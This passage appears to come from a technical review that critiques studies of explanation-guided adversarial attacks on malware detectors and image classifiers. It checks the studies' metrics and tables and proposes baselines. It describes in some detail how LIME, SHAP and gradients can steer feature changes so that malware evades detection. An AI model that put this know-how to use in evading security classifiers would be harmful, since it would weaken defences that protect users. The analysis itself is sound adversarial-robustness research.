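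The correct values are similar either way. Both mistakes would also fit the researchers' claim that the remaining 45% of inputs have a low PSPP.

If the same mistake affects all eight classifiers, the average HCR should be 42% in the first case and between 34% and 48% in the second. Even if the other six figures are correct, lowering the two EMBER figures to their maximum possible values reduces the average to 48%. The 55% average is therefore too high under the paper's definition, unless the accuracies are wrong or come from a different set of attacks. Determining which is true would require the counts for individual files.

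Two smaller discrepancies are easier to explain. LightGBM's accuracy fell by 41.24 percentage points, but the paper gives 40.94, the result of subtracting from 97% instead of 97.3%. The text also mentions a 94% drop in accuracy for the multilayer perceptron, while the table gives 89.95%. The 94% figure matches the share of files the classifier mislabeled after the attack.

Neither of the two possible HCR mistakes would affect the APE.

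### Low scores and neutral changes

Amich and Eshete read a low HCR as a sign that an attack made many misdirected changes. The multilayer perceptron's results suggest another cause. The attack fooled it on 93.95% of files, and the HCR is 34.56%, so by the formula 59.39% of files evaded detection with a PSPP of 0.5 or less.

With two labels and no neutral changes, each of those files would have a PSPE of at least 0.5. Together they would contribute at least 29.7 percentage points to the APE, which is only 32.96%. Even if the other files had no misdirected changes, the average PSPE of the low-scoring files couldn't exceed 0.555. Most of them must therefore have had nearly equal numbers of correctly directed and misdirected changes, or included some neutral ones. Recalculating with either of the two possible mistakes in the HCR allows even fewer misdirected changes.

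Both possibilities are realistic. Ties at 0.5 are common in files with few changes, and limiting the number of features in LIME's explanations would make many changes neutral. Amich and Eshete don't state whether they set such a limit. On EMBER, if the limit were ten features, PSPP could exceed 0.5 only for files with fewer than 20 changes.

### Comparison with chance

We can't tell whether an APE of 36% is high without knowing what an attack that picks features at random would score. Amich and Eshete don't report such a baseline.

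Suppose each change has an equal chance of being correctly directed or misdirected, none is neutral, and every file evades. The expected APE is 50%. The expected HCR depends on the number of changes, because even numbers allow ties:

| Changes per file | Expected HCR |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 10 | 38% |
| Any odd number | 50% |

Four of the five CuckooTrace classifiers have an HCR between 33% and 37%, well within this range. Coin flips could have produced these HCRs, but the classifiers' APEs run from 33% to 61%, so a 50:50 split is too simple a model for all of them.

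A better baseline would use only the features available to the attacker. If a malicious file lacked 1,400 features, and 850 of them would support the label "malware" once added, an attack that added absent features at random would have an expected PSPE of 850/1,400, or 61%. The random forest's APE is also 61%, so chance alone could produce it.

The baseline should also follow the same stopping rule as the real attack. Since the malware attack stops as soon as the label changes, the last change to every evading file must have lowered the malware score. So in a file with only two changes, at least one helped, even if the attacker picked both at random. This rule favors short attacks, so a classifier that takes only one or two steps to fool may have a low APE for that reason alone.

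For each file, an analyst could run the attack several times with features in a random order, explain the results and compare their average PSPE with the original attack's. This would show whether the original attack's changes were any better than random ones.

### What a high error rate indicates about a classifier

Amich and Eshete interpret a high APE as robustness "at the level of a single feature perturbation". On average, more than 60% of the changes to the random forest's files were misdirected, so they rank it first, followed by extra trees and the digit classifier. But the attack cut the random forest's accuracy to 18.61%. Logistic regression, the digit classifier and LightGBM all kept more of their accuracy. LightGBM kept the most, at 56.06%, but has the second-lowest APE.

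If misdirected changes were a sign of robustness, classifiers with a higher APE should be more accurate under attack. Across all eight classifiers, the correlation between APE and accuracy under attack is −0.29. For the five CuckooTrace classifiers it is +0.57, which fits the researchers' interpretation better. But with only five classifiers, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance almost a third of the time.

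Logistic regression shows that the APE may instead measure how little the attacker knows about the model. As the CuckooTrace features are all yes/no and the attack only switches them on, the sign of a feature's weight determines whether adding it helps or hurts the attack. If LIME recovered those signs correctly, an average of 39% of the attacker's changes switched on features that raise the model's malware score. An attacker could have avoided all of these errors by knowing the weights, or by seeing the model's confidence scores and testing each feature with a single query. The model would be just as easy to fool if the figure were zero.

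An additive attack that follows the gradient would make no misdirected changes to this model. The gradient is less reliable for neural networks and doesn't exist in a useful form for decision trees, so this result doesn't apply to all eight classifiers. But it shows that the 36% average describes these particular attacks and not evasion in general.

The explanation method could also contribute to the random forest's high APE. Amich and Eshete acknowledge that LIME, which fits a linear model, may be less accurate and less stable for complex classifiers such as random forests and extra trees. These two have the highest APEs of the eight classifiers. If LIME often gets the sign wrong for them, its errors would push the APE towards 50% whatever the attack did. But if those errors were equally common in both directions, they wouldn't push it above 50%, so they couldn't fully account for the random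 forest's 61%.

The attack on LightGBM failed on 56.06% of files, but the APE is only 7.47%. Even if all the misdirected changes were in files where the attack failed, those files would have an average PSPE of only 13%, so misdirected changes are unlikely to explain most of the failures. The changes may have been too small, or in features that matter little to the classifier. Many changes that weren't counted as misdirected may also not have helped at all, because an attribution evaluates a numerical feature's new value and not the change that produced it.

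### Tables compared with images

The experiment includes two tabular datasets and one image dataset, which makes it tempting to compare tables with images. These are the averages for each dataset:

| Dataset | Type | Average HCR | Average APE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | table | 41% | 45% |
| EMBER | table | 96% | 6% |
| MNIST | image | 44% | 49% |

The two tabular datasets differ by 39 percentage points in APE, while CuckooTrace and MNIST differ by only 4. These results give little indication of what share of misdirected changes is typical of tabular data, if any is.

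Even a large difference between the results for tables and images would be hard to interpret, because the digit experiment also used a different attack, a different explanation method and ten labels instead of two. The choice between LIME and SHAP affects how many changes count as neutral, and the PSPP threshold is harder to reach with ten labels.

The digit classifier's APE of 49% is close to what we would expect from the attack's design. Because the noise is random, the count mainly measures the share of background pixels that support the true digit after the noise has altered them, which depends largely on the network and the image. If about half of the changed pixels support any given digit and the other half oppose it, both parts of the PSPP are close to the threshold of 0.5. A few pixels can then determine whether an image counts towards the HCR.

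Amich and Eshete suggest that features taken from the file itself, as in EMBER, are more sensitive to changes than records of a program's behavior, as in CuckooTrace. The closest comparison is between the two neural networks, which had the same explanation method, number of labels and general type of attack. The attacks fooled the network on 94% of files for CuckooTrace and 88% for EMBER, but the APE was 33% for CuckooTrace and 5% for EMBER.

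This difference is too large to dismiss, but it could have several causes. The EMBER network had far more training data, and the networks may have had different structures. More importantly, many EMBER features are numerical. When the attack raises a count or a size, the attribution can oppose the label "malware" even if the increase made the file look more suspicious, as in the earlier example with 40 text strings. An attack on CuckooTrace always switches a feature from 0 to 1, so this error is much less likely there. Undoing EMBER's changes one at a time would show whether its low APE is real.

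Amich and Eshete altered the lists of features and not the files, so neither malware attack had to produce a working program. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, lists three kinds of restriction on realistic attacks: some features must stay fixed, each feature has permitted values, and some features depend on others. The EMBER attack respected permitted ranges, but a single addition to a real file would change its size, byte frequencies and perhaps its text strings at the same time. An attacker who wanted only one of these changes would cause the others too, and some of them could be misdirected, so the APE could be higher for real files.

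A fair comparison of tables and images would hold everything else as constant as possible. An analyst could train the same type of network on CuckooTrace and on a two-digit version of MNIST, such as 4s and 9s in pure black and white. The analyst could then attack both networks by switching on the same number of randomly chosen features, and use the same explanation method for both. Any remaining difference would depend on these two datasets, so the analyst would need several tables and image collections before drawing conclusions about either type of data.

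### Counts for gradient attacks

In *EG-Booster*, Amich and Eshete studied stronger attacks on images, including the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini and Wagner attack. They counted how many pixel changes their tool added to or removed from each attack, but didn't report HCR or APE.

The tool first explains the original image with SHAP and finds the pixels that oppose the true label. It restores these pixels to their original values one at a time. If the attack had fooled the classifier and restoring a pixel would make it fail, the tool puts the change back. If the attack still fails after this step, the tool adds changes to pixels that support the true label. The resulting score is

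average perturbation change = (1/N) · Σ (added − removed) / (changes in the original attack)

The score is a net change, so −5% could mean that the tool removed 5% of the changes and added none, or that it removed 50% and added 45%. The score is most informative when the original attack nearly always succeeds, because the tool then has little reason to add anything, so the following table includes only gradient attacks that fooled the classifier on more than 80% of images before the tool altered them. CIFAR-10 is the collection of small color photographs mentioned earlier.

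| Classifier | Attack and size limit | Evasion rate before | Evasion rate after | Average perturbation change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | Projected gradient descent, Euclidean | 99.80% | 99.89% | −5.46% |
| MNIST network | Carlini and Wagner, Euclidean | 99.14% | 99.72% | −15.36% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Fast gradient sign method, L∞ | 83.04% | 87.45% | −49.62% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Projected gradient descent, L∞ | 91.07% | 92.34% | −51.15% |
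| CIFAR-10 network | Carlini and Wagner, Euclidean | 99.22% | 99.22% | −52.16% |
| CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained | Projected gradient descent, L∞ | 86.25% | 86.76% | −46.51% |
| CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained | Carlini and Wagner, Euclidean | 99.00% | 99.75% | −51.20% |

About half of the changes to CIFAR-10 photographs were unnecessary by this count, even for gradient attacks. The share was much smaller for MNIST, possibly because the tool restores only pixels with a negative attribution. Most of a digit image is black background, where many pixels may have an attribution of zero.

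Amich and Eshete conclude that the original attacks made many "non-consequential" changes. This is a weaker finding than that the attacks were misdirected, because a change can help the attacker slightly and still be unnecessary if the other changes are enough to fool the classifier. The L∞ attacks could easily include such unnecessary changes, since they could move each pixel value by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the limit of 8/255 in Rossolini's ImageNet tests.

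The result for the Carlini and Wagner attack is more surprising, because this attack searches for the smallest successful alteration. It measures size by Euclidean distance rather than by the number of changed pixels, so it can spread tiny shifts over thousands of pixel values. Restoring many of them may make almost no difference to the alteration's size or the classifier's scores.

The count may also be too high. As printed, the algorithm adds one to the number of removed changes whenever it restores a pixel without spoiling the attack, even if the attack never altered that pixel. This matters little for an attack that changes almost every pixel, but it would inflate the score for one that changes only a few. If the original attack failed, the algorithm counts every pixel that opposed the true label as a removed change, because there is no successful attack to spoil.

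To help interpret the reductions of about 50%, an analyst could undo the same number of changes at random, with the same check after each step, and compare the results. If random removal worked just as well, the experiment would show that the attacks made more changes than they needed, but not that SHAP had identified the less useful ones.

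## Attacks confined to important or to unimportant features

If an explanation method correctly identifies the features that drive a prediction, attacks that may change only those features should succeed more often, and attacks that must leave them alone should succeed less easily. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly by counting wrong labels or measuring how large a change an attack needs. Neither measurement depends on an explanation method.

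The first prediction can't hold for every attack. A restriction only removes options, so it never helps an attack that already finds the best permitted change. Suppose a linear score gives two pixels the weights 4 and 3, and the attacker may move each pixel by up to 0.1. Changing both pixels lowers the score by up to 0.7, but changing only the pixel with weight 4 lowers it by at most 0.4. Directing an attack towards important features helps only if it would otherwise search badly or waste a limited budget. A large gain may therefore be due to a good explanation, a weak original attack, or both.

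### The guided rerun of 2021

Amich and Eshete repeated their attacks on the eight classifiers, but allowed changes only to features that supported the true label. They identified these features by explaining each original input, using LIME for malware and SHAP for digits as before. Any positive attribution, however small, made a feature eligible. They excluded neutral features because these seemed to have no effect, and opposing features because these already helped the attacker.

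Each cell in this table gives the unguided result first and the guided result second.

| Dataset | Classifier | Post-attack accuracy | HCR | APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | Multilayer perceptron | 6.05% → 0% | 34.56% → 92.03% | 32.96% → 14.22% |
| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 21.75% → 0% | 34.96% → 96.25% | 38.92% → 6% |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 18.61% → 0% | 36.09% → 48.53% | 60.73% → 51.31% |
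| CuckooTrace | Decision tree | 7.8% → 1.41% | 66.85% → 98.84% | 37.86% → 3.41% |
| CuckooTrace | Extra trees | 16.27% → 0% | 33.41% → 48.11% | 54.62% → 1.21% |
| EMBER | LightGBM | 56.06% → 27.16% | 95.03% → 99.58% | 7.47% → 2.69% |
| EMBER | Deep neural network | 12.08% → 11.7% | 96.72% → 97.8% | 4.89% → 2.71% |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 33.1% → 24.67% | 44.31% → 64.5% | 49.40% → 43.4% |

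Post-attack accuracy fell by about 13.4 percentage points on average, and the APE fell by about 20. HCR rose by an average of 27 points according to the paper's text, but by 25.5 according to the figures in its tables.

The fall in accuracy is the most convincing of these results because it depends only on the classifiers' labels, but it ranged from 29 points for LightGBM to less than half a point for the deep neural network. Amich and Eshete think the attacks on CuckooTrace succeeded almost completely because its features are all yes/no, so a single flip produces the full effect a feature can have.

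The guided attacker also had more information, because LIME collects the classifier's output for many variants of each file. An attacker could have used the same number of queries to test individual features directly. Amich and Eshete don't compare their guided attack with one like this, or with an attack confined to the same number of randomly chosen features. Their result suggests that the signs of the attributions contain useful information, but not that an explanation is the best way to get it.

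### What the guided scores reveal about the measures

The extra-trees classifier has an HCR of 48.11%, even though every file evaded it and the APE is 1.21%. By the formula, the other 51.89% of files had a PSPP of 0.5 or less. Even if those files contained all the misdirected changes, an average of only 2.3% of their changes would be misdirected. With two labels, the three shares sum to one, so on average at least 47.7% of the changes in those files must have been neutral. The low HCR therefore reflects neutral changes rather than misdirected ones. A limit on the number of features in LIME's explanations could have produced these neutral changes.

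The random forest's results are harder to explain. Every feature that the attack changed had supported the label "malware" beforehand, and every file evaded detection, yet 51% of the changes counted as misdirected. Interactions between features could have reversed some of the signs, or LIME could have been wrong about them before or after the attack. Either way, the APE was above 50% when the classifier missed every file, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high APE indicates robustness.

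Logistic regression offers a rough check on LIME. An absent feature can support a label only if the explanation compares its absence with its presence, using a reference value r between 0 and 1. In a linear model with weight w, the attribution is −wr when the feature is absent and w(1 − r) when it is present. These always have opposite signs, so adding a feature whose absence supported "malware" must move the prediction away from "malware", as the explanation implies. Logistic regression turns the linear score into a probability, but each feature still pushes that probability in only one direction. The APE should therefore be zero, and the reported 6% probably comes from errors in LIME's signs.

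This calculation requires an assumption about the software. Amich and Eshete describe LIME as setting features to zero, but then every absent feature would be neutral, and their attack, which adds features, would have nothing to change. They must have used a reference value other than zero or allowed the guided attack to remove features as well.

Some of the HCRs are again impossibly high. LightGBM's guided HCR is 99.58%, although only 72.84% of files evaded it, and the figures for the deep neural network and the decision tree also exceed their evasion rates. If Amich and Eshete divided by the number of evading inputs throughout, the correct average HCR would be about 42% without guidance and 74% with it, so the error would not account for the rise.

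### EG-Booster on weaker attacks

The follow-up tool, EG-Booster, first removes non-consequential changes and then adds consequential ones. When Amich and Eshete applied it to attacks that already succeeded on most images, it mainly removed changes. Adding changes matters more for attacks that often fail. In that step, the tool goes through the pixels that support the true label and adds a random change to each, shrinking it if the total change to the image exceeds the size limit. It stops when the predicted label changes.

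These results are for attacks that on their own fooled the classifier on less than 80% of images. The basic iterative method and the momentum iterative method are repeated versions of the fast gradient sign method. HopSkipJump and SPSA estimate a useful direction by querying the classifier.

| Classifier | Attack and size limit | Evasion rate before | Evasion rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | Fast gradient sign method, L∞ | 28.20% | 89.71% |
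| MNIST network | Basic iterative method, L∞ | 49.92% | 89.08% |
| MNIST network | Projected gradient descent, L∞ | 55.09% | 88.69% |
| MNIST network | Momentum iterative method, L∞ | 41.34% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Fast gradient sign method, Euclidean | 22.36% | 30.14% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Projected gradient descent, Euclidean | 22.46% | 31.12% |
| CIFAR-10 network | HopSkipJump, L∞ | 14.04% | 28.87% |
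| CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained | Fast gradient sign method, L∞ | 73.27% | 74.73% |
| CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained | Fast gradient sign method, Euclidean | 9.75% | 18.05% |
| CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained | Projected gradient descent, Euclidean | 9.66% | 18.37% |
| CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained | SPSA, L∞ | 10.80% | 23.46% |

Across all the attacks they tried, Amich and Eshete report average gains of 28.78 points on the MNIST network, 6.23 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 5.41 on the adversarially trained one. The last two gains are similar, so adversarial training did little to reduce the tool's benefit.

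The large gains on MNIST depend as much on the original attacks as on the explanations. Projected gradient descent fooled the network on 99.80% of images with a Euclidean limit of 0.3, but on only 55.09% with an L∞ limit of 0.3. A change whose Euclidean size is at most 0.3 can't move any pixel by more than 0.3, so the L∞ limit allowed every change that the Euclidean limit did, and the L∞ attack should have done at least as well. Unless the software applied one of the limits incorrectly, the L∞ attack searched badly, and even with EG-Booster's help it fooled the network less often than it could have.

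Some of the baselines on photographs were weak too. The undefended CIFAR-10 network mislabels 13.59% of test images without any attack. Amich and Eshete calculate evasion rates over the whole test set, so HopSkipJump's 14.04% evasion rate may come almost entirely from ordinary errors.

EG-Booster also keeps trying changes and checking the label until one works. This extra search would raise the evasion rate somewhat wherever it put the changes. Amich and Eshete don't report a version that adds changes to randomly chosen pixels, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from SHAP.

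### An attack built on SHAP values

Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, disagree with the rule that an attacker should leave opposing features alone. Neighboring pixels carry much the same information, so if an attack neutralizes only the pixels that support "cat", the cat's outline may survive as a gap in the picture. They argue that an attacker must also strengthen the pixels that count against the label. This is plausible, but they do not compare attacks with and without that step.

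The attack relies on a pattern found in four image datasets. Very dark and very bright pixels tended to have the largest attributions, while pixels of intermediate brightness, around 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, had attributions near zero. The attack is meant to move strongly supporting pixels towards this neutral brightness and strongly opposing pixels towards black or white. Each change is proportional to the size of the pixel's attribution.

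The formula in the paper does not match the description. It uses the attribution's absolute value, so it darkens bright pixels and brightens dark ones whether they support or oppose the label. Moving opposing pixels towards the neutral range should weaken the evidence against the label. Using the signed attribution instead would make the formula match the description.

Mollard and colleagues compared their attack with a version of the fast gradient sign method:

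| Dataset | Evasion rate, gradient attack | Evasion rate, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 52% | 73% |
| Cats and dogs | 98% | 89% |
| MNIST | 34% | 60% |
| Human faces | 69% | 98% |

They chose the strength of each attack by eye, so that the alterations were barely visible or, for MNIST, about equally visible. They didn't hold any measure of size constant, so the SHAP attack may have changed the images more on the three datasets where it did better. They attribute the difference to uninformative gradients in some networks, and they found images on which the gradient attack made the classifier more confident in the correct label. The experiment shows that SHAP values can direct a successful attack, but it is weak evidence that they direct one better than gradients do.

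### Moving a fixed budget towards important pixels

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, controlled the budget much more carefully. They allowed an average change of 4/255 per pixel value and gave each pixel its own maximum, typically about 12/255. In their main tests, they applied the same limits to every attack and used the same images.

Their measure of importance is the size of the gradient of the true label's score at the original image, so it shows how sensitive that score is to each pixel but not whether the pixel supports the label. They rescale these values to an average of 1 and add a reward to the attack's usual objective:

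reward = (λ/(D·b)) · Σᵢ (Mᵢ − 1) · |δᵢ|

Here Mᵢ is the importance of value i, δᵢ is its change, D is the number of values in the image, b is the average budget, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The software uses a smooth approximation to |δᵢ|. Each unit of change to a value with an importance of 3 adds two units of reward, while each unit of change to a value with an importance of 0.5 subtracts half a unit. The guidance favors changes to important pixels but doesn't prevent changes to unimportant ones.

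Shirian and Vadaei tested the attacks on ten existing classifiers trained to resist them. The guided attack had a higher evasion rate than the best of three comparison attacks on all ten, by 2.5 to 17.7 points. It put 19% to 30% of its total change into the most important tenth of each image. The comparison attacks put about 11% there, close to the 10% that an even spread would give.

They altered the importance map to find out why guidance helped. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 labels.

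| Map used for guidance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Random | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Reversed, favoring unimportant pixels | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Original | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A random map produced between 31% and 43% of the full gain, so part of the benefit came from distributing the budget unevenly, regardless of which pixels received more. On both CIFAR datasets, even a map that favored unimportant pixels was better than no map. But the original map was clearly the best on all three datasets. Because the random map is an appropriate control, the original map's advantage over it is the most direct evidence so far for the first prediction.

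The ImageNet result of 36.8% uses a guidance strength, λ, that Shirian and Vadaei had chosen on separate images. When they tried other values on the 500 test images, the evasion rate was 40.8% at λ = 0.35, 43.0% at 0.75 and 41.0% at 1. The share of the change in important pixels kept growing as λ increased, so concentrating the change further did not always raise the evasion rate. Choosing the best of these test results afterwards would exaggerate the gain.

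The guided attack also made larger changes to individual pixels than the comparison attacks did. Its largest change averaged 16.9/255 across the four ImageNet classifiers, against 11.5/255 to 13.7/255 for the others, and its images differed more from the originals on measures of visual similarity. These larger changes don't seem to explain its success, because its evasion rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet stayed at 19.6% and 36.8% when Shirian and Vadaei capped every change at 12/255.

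As with EG-Booster, the attacks that benefited were not the strongest available. Shirian and Vadaei adapted a specialized attack for limits on total change to the same restrictions, but gave it no importance map. It fooled one ImageNet classifier on 69.0% of photographs, compared with 36.0% for their guided attack.

### Barring the important features

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, tested both predictions with one measure. For any set of features S, Robustness-S is the size of the smallest alteration that changes the label while leaving every feature outside S alone:

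Robustness-S = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), and δᵢ = 0 for every i outside S

They calculate it twice for each explanation. A good explanation should give a low value when the attack may change only the features that the explanation ranks as important, and a high value when the attack may change only the remaining features.

For a linear score with Euclidean distance, Robustness-S is the score's distance from the threshold divided by the length of the weight vector within S. Suppose the two pixels have weights 4 and 3, and the score is 1.2 above the threshold. Reaching the threshold requires a change of 1.2/4, or 0.30, if only the first pixel changes, 1.2/3, or 0.40, if only the second does, and 1.2/5, or 0.24, if both do. An explanation that ranks the first pixel higher therefore scores 0.30 when the attack is confined to its top feature and 0.40 when the attack can't change that feature.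 The opposite ranking would reverse these values.

Finding the smallest alteration exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Hsieh and colleagues estimated it with projected gradient descent, resetting changes to forbidden features to zero after each step. The true minimum may be smaller than their estimate. They varied how many top-ranked features counted as important, plotted the results, and summarized each curve by the area under it. The table gives averages over 100 random examples per dataset. Yahoo! Answers is a text dataset, and Greedy-AS is their own explanation method.

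| Ranking of features | MNIST, barred | MNIST, confined | ImageNet, barred | ImageNet, confined | Yahoo! Answers, barred | Yahoo! Answers, confined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.44 | 193.75 | 17.98 | 56.11 | 1.71 | 7.64 |
| SHAP | 75.48 | 101.49 | 18.25 | 60.02 | 1.81 | 3.34 |
| Gradient | 88.00 | 91.72 | 27.13 | 45.53 | 1.97 | 2.91 |
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 | 2.13 | 2.41 |

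Higher is better in the "barred" columns, where the attack can't change the important features, and lower is better in the "confined" columns. The gradient ranking beat the random one on every test, consistent with both predictions. SHAP also did better than chance on digits and text. On photographs, barring attacks from the features SHAP ranked as important made them hardly any harder than barring them from random features, and confining attacks to SHAP's important features made them slightly harder than confining them to random ones, when it should have made them easier.

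SHAP's reference value may be part of the reason. Hsieh and colleagues used zero, which is black in a digit image, so a black pixel has an attribution of zero even if brightening it would change the label. In one of their examples, filling in the black area at the upper left of a 7 would make it look like a 9. An attacker can exploit such pixels, but an explanation that uses black as its reference ranks them as unimportant. On photographs, where few pixels are exactly black, noise in the SHAP estimates could matter more.

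The comparison also favors the gradient ranking, because projected gradient descent follows gradients. In the linear example, the gradient is the weights, and Robustness-S depends on the weights and not on the features' current values. A different type of attack might narrow the gap between SHAP and the gradient ranking.

*c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) scores an explanation by the size of the smallest alteration that changes the label while the features in the explanation keep their original values. This corresponds to the "barred" half of the test for an explanation of fixed size. In the two-pixel example, an explanation containing only the first pixel has a c-Eval of 0.40, and one containing only the second has a c-Eval of 0.30. The score alone doesn't show whether an attacker could succeed by changing only the features in the explanation.

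### A proof for guaranteed explanations

The second prediction has been proved for one kind of explanation. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It proves that explanations and adversarial examples are dual, meaning that every explanation conflicts with every adversarial example on at least one feature.

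Suppose a detector labels a program as malware if the program starts itself when the computer boots and either contacts a remote server or contains compressed code. Suppose also that a particular program has all three features.

| | Changes {autostart} | Changes {network, compression} |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation {autostart, network} | autostart in common | network in common |
| Explanation {autostart, compression} | autostart in common | compression in common |

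The rows show the two explanations, which are the minimal sets of features that guarantee the label "malware", and the columns show the two minimal attacks that remove it. Every row shares a feature with every column, because an attack that left a whole explanation unchanged would leave the label guaranteed. We can also work out one list from the other, since the explanations are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one feature from each minimal attack.

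An attacker who cannot change any of the features in such an explanation therefore cannot succeed at all. The theorem does not establish the first prediction, however. Suppose a simpler detector labels a program as malware if the program contacts a server or contains compressed code, and one program does both. The server contact guarantees the label by itself, so it is a complete explanation. But an attacker who may change only that feature will fail, because the compressed code still triggers the label. This is the logical version of Mollard and colleagues' point about redundant pixels.

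LIME and SHAP don't provide this guarantee, so the theorem doesn't apply to the explanations that Amich and Eshete used.

### Evenly spread attributions

If an attacker can succeed by changing the few features that a classifier relies on most, a classifier that relies on many features equally should be harder to fool. Suppose two malware detectors each give a file a score of 0.90, and a file escapes detection when its score falls to zero. In the first detector, two features contribute 0.45 each, and in the second, ten features contribute 0.09 each. An attacker who can cancel one feature at a time needs two changes against the first detector and ten against the second.

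One simple measure of evenness is the average size of the attributions divided by the largest. Over ten features, this ratio is 0.09/0.45 = 0.2 for the first detector and 1 for the second.

In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) found a strong connection between robustness and attributions spread evenly across features when they multiplied each gradient by the feature's value or used integrated gradients. Integrated gradients add up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual input. Plain gradients did not reliably indicate robustness.

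The connection is less direct than in the example, since attackers often add features to an Android program instead of removing them. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives every absent feature an attribution of zero, so the score covers only the features that an additive attack can't change. It can still indicate robustness if a classifier that spreads its weight evenly over present features does the same for absent ones. The result supports using attributions to compare classifiers, but it doesn't test whether attributions identify the right features to attack in a particular program.

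### When the same method guides and scores

An attack guided by an explanation method will tend to score well when evaluated with the same method, even where the method is wrong. Suppose adding a certain library raises a detector's malware score by 0.20, but LIME estimates the library's weight as −0.10, perhaps because it assigns the library the effect of another that usually accompanies it. With a reference value of 0.5, the absent library has an attribution of −0.10 · (0 − 0.5), or +0.05. Its absence seems to support the label "malware", so a guided attack adds it. The attribution is now −0.10 · (1 − 0.5), or −0.05, and the change counts as correctly directed even though it raised the malware score.

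This objection applies to part of the 2021 rerun. Amich and Eshete used the same explanation method to choose the changes and to calculate HCR and APE, so these measures were likely to improve even if some of the signs were wrong, although the random forest shows that improvement was not inevitable. The improvement therefore can't independently confirm that the guided changes were better. The fall in post-attack accuracy and the evasion rates in the EG-Booster experiments and both 2026 studies can provide independent confirmation, because the classifier's labels don't depend on the explanation.

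Hsieh and colleagues faced a similar problem. Greedy-AS chooses features by calculating Robustness-S, so they acknowledge that its top scores on that measure are unsurprising. They therefore also inserted or deleted the highest-ranked features and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Greedy-AS came first in five of six comparisons, and SHAP did better in the other, the deletion test on photographs. This evidence is more independent, but not completely, because Hsieh and colleagues argue that optimizing Robustness-S also tends to improve the insertion and deletion scores.

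These extra tests showed how much better an explanation can do when it shares the test's assumptions. SHAP, which used zero as its reference value, did much better when the test also replaced missing features with values near zero, and significantly worse when the test used 0.75, 1 or random values.

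## How reliable explanations are on attacked inputs

Whether a change counts as correctly directed or misdirected depends on the sign an explanation method gives the changed feature, and different methods can give the same feature different signs. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied three explanation methods to a neural network that detects vulnerable source code. For the text-copying function wcscpy, one method gave a positive attribution, another a negative one, and the third almost none. If these attributions were for the true label, a change to that word would count as misdirected under the first method, correctly directed under the second, and close to neutral under the third.

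An explanation has to meet three requirements before an analyst can trust its signs:

- Faithfulness means that the attributions match the classifier's behavior, so that a feature with a positive attribution really does support the label.
- Stability means that repeated runs on the same input give the same attributions.
- Resistance to manipulation means that nobody can alter the explanation without a matching change in how the classifier reaches its decision.

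Attacked inputs are a hard case for explanation methods because they can differ from anything in the training data, and researchers mostly test these methods on ordinary inputs. A method's stability doesn't show that it is faithful, because a method that gave every feature the same attribution would be perfectly stable without reflecting which features drive the prediction.

### Removing the highest-ranked features

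Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six explanation methods on four neural networks. Two detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files and one finds vulnerabilities in source code. The comparison helped Amich and Eshete choose their methods.

To test faithfulness, Warnecke and colleagues removed the k features with the highest attributions, usually by setting them to zero, and recorded the classifier's score for its original label. They repeated this for increasing k and calculated the area under the resulting curve. The score should fall quickly if the removed features drive the prediction, so a smaller area means a more faithful explanation. To test stability, they ran each method three times and measured the share of the top 10 features that two runs had in common (the top 50 for one network with very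 long inputs). The table shows averages over the four networks.

| Method | Needs the network's inner workings | Area under the removal curve | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| LRP | yes | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | no | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Gradients | yes | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | no | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | no | 0.823 | 0.279 |

LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the prediction score backwards through the network and divides it among the features. LEMNA, a method related to LIME, fits a mixture of linear models.

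Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP. They suggest LIME, which their results support over SHAP and LEMNA, only when the network's inner workings are unavailable. Neither integrated gradients nor LRP works on the four tree-based classifiers in the 2021 experiments. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees, can calculate exact Shapley values for such models without random sampling.

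SHAP's poor result applies to Kernel SHAP, which treats the classifier as a black box. Amich and Eshete explained digits with Deep Explainer, which uses the network's inner workings, so we can infer little from that result about their digit experiment.

The removal test also focuses on the features with the highest attributions, while PSPP and PSPE use the sign of every changed feature. An explanation could rank the top ten features correctly, pass the test and still have the wrong sign for hundreds of minor ones.

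### Tests that follow a trend

Removing features can also lower a classifier's score just by damaging the input. In one example from He, Chen and colleagues, deleting the 20% of words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered a "vulnerable" score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. They call this random dominance. It probably happens because a code fragment with missing words is unlike anything the network was trained on, whichever words are missing.

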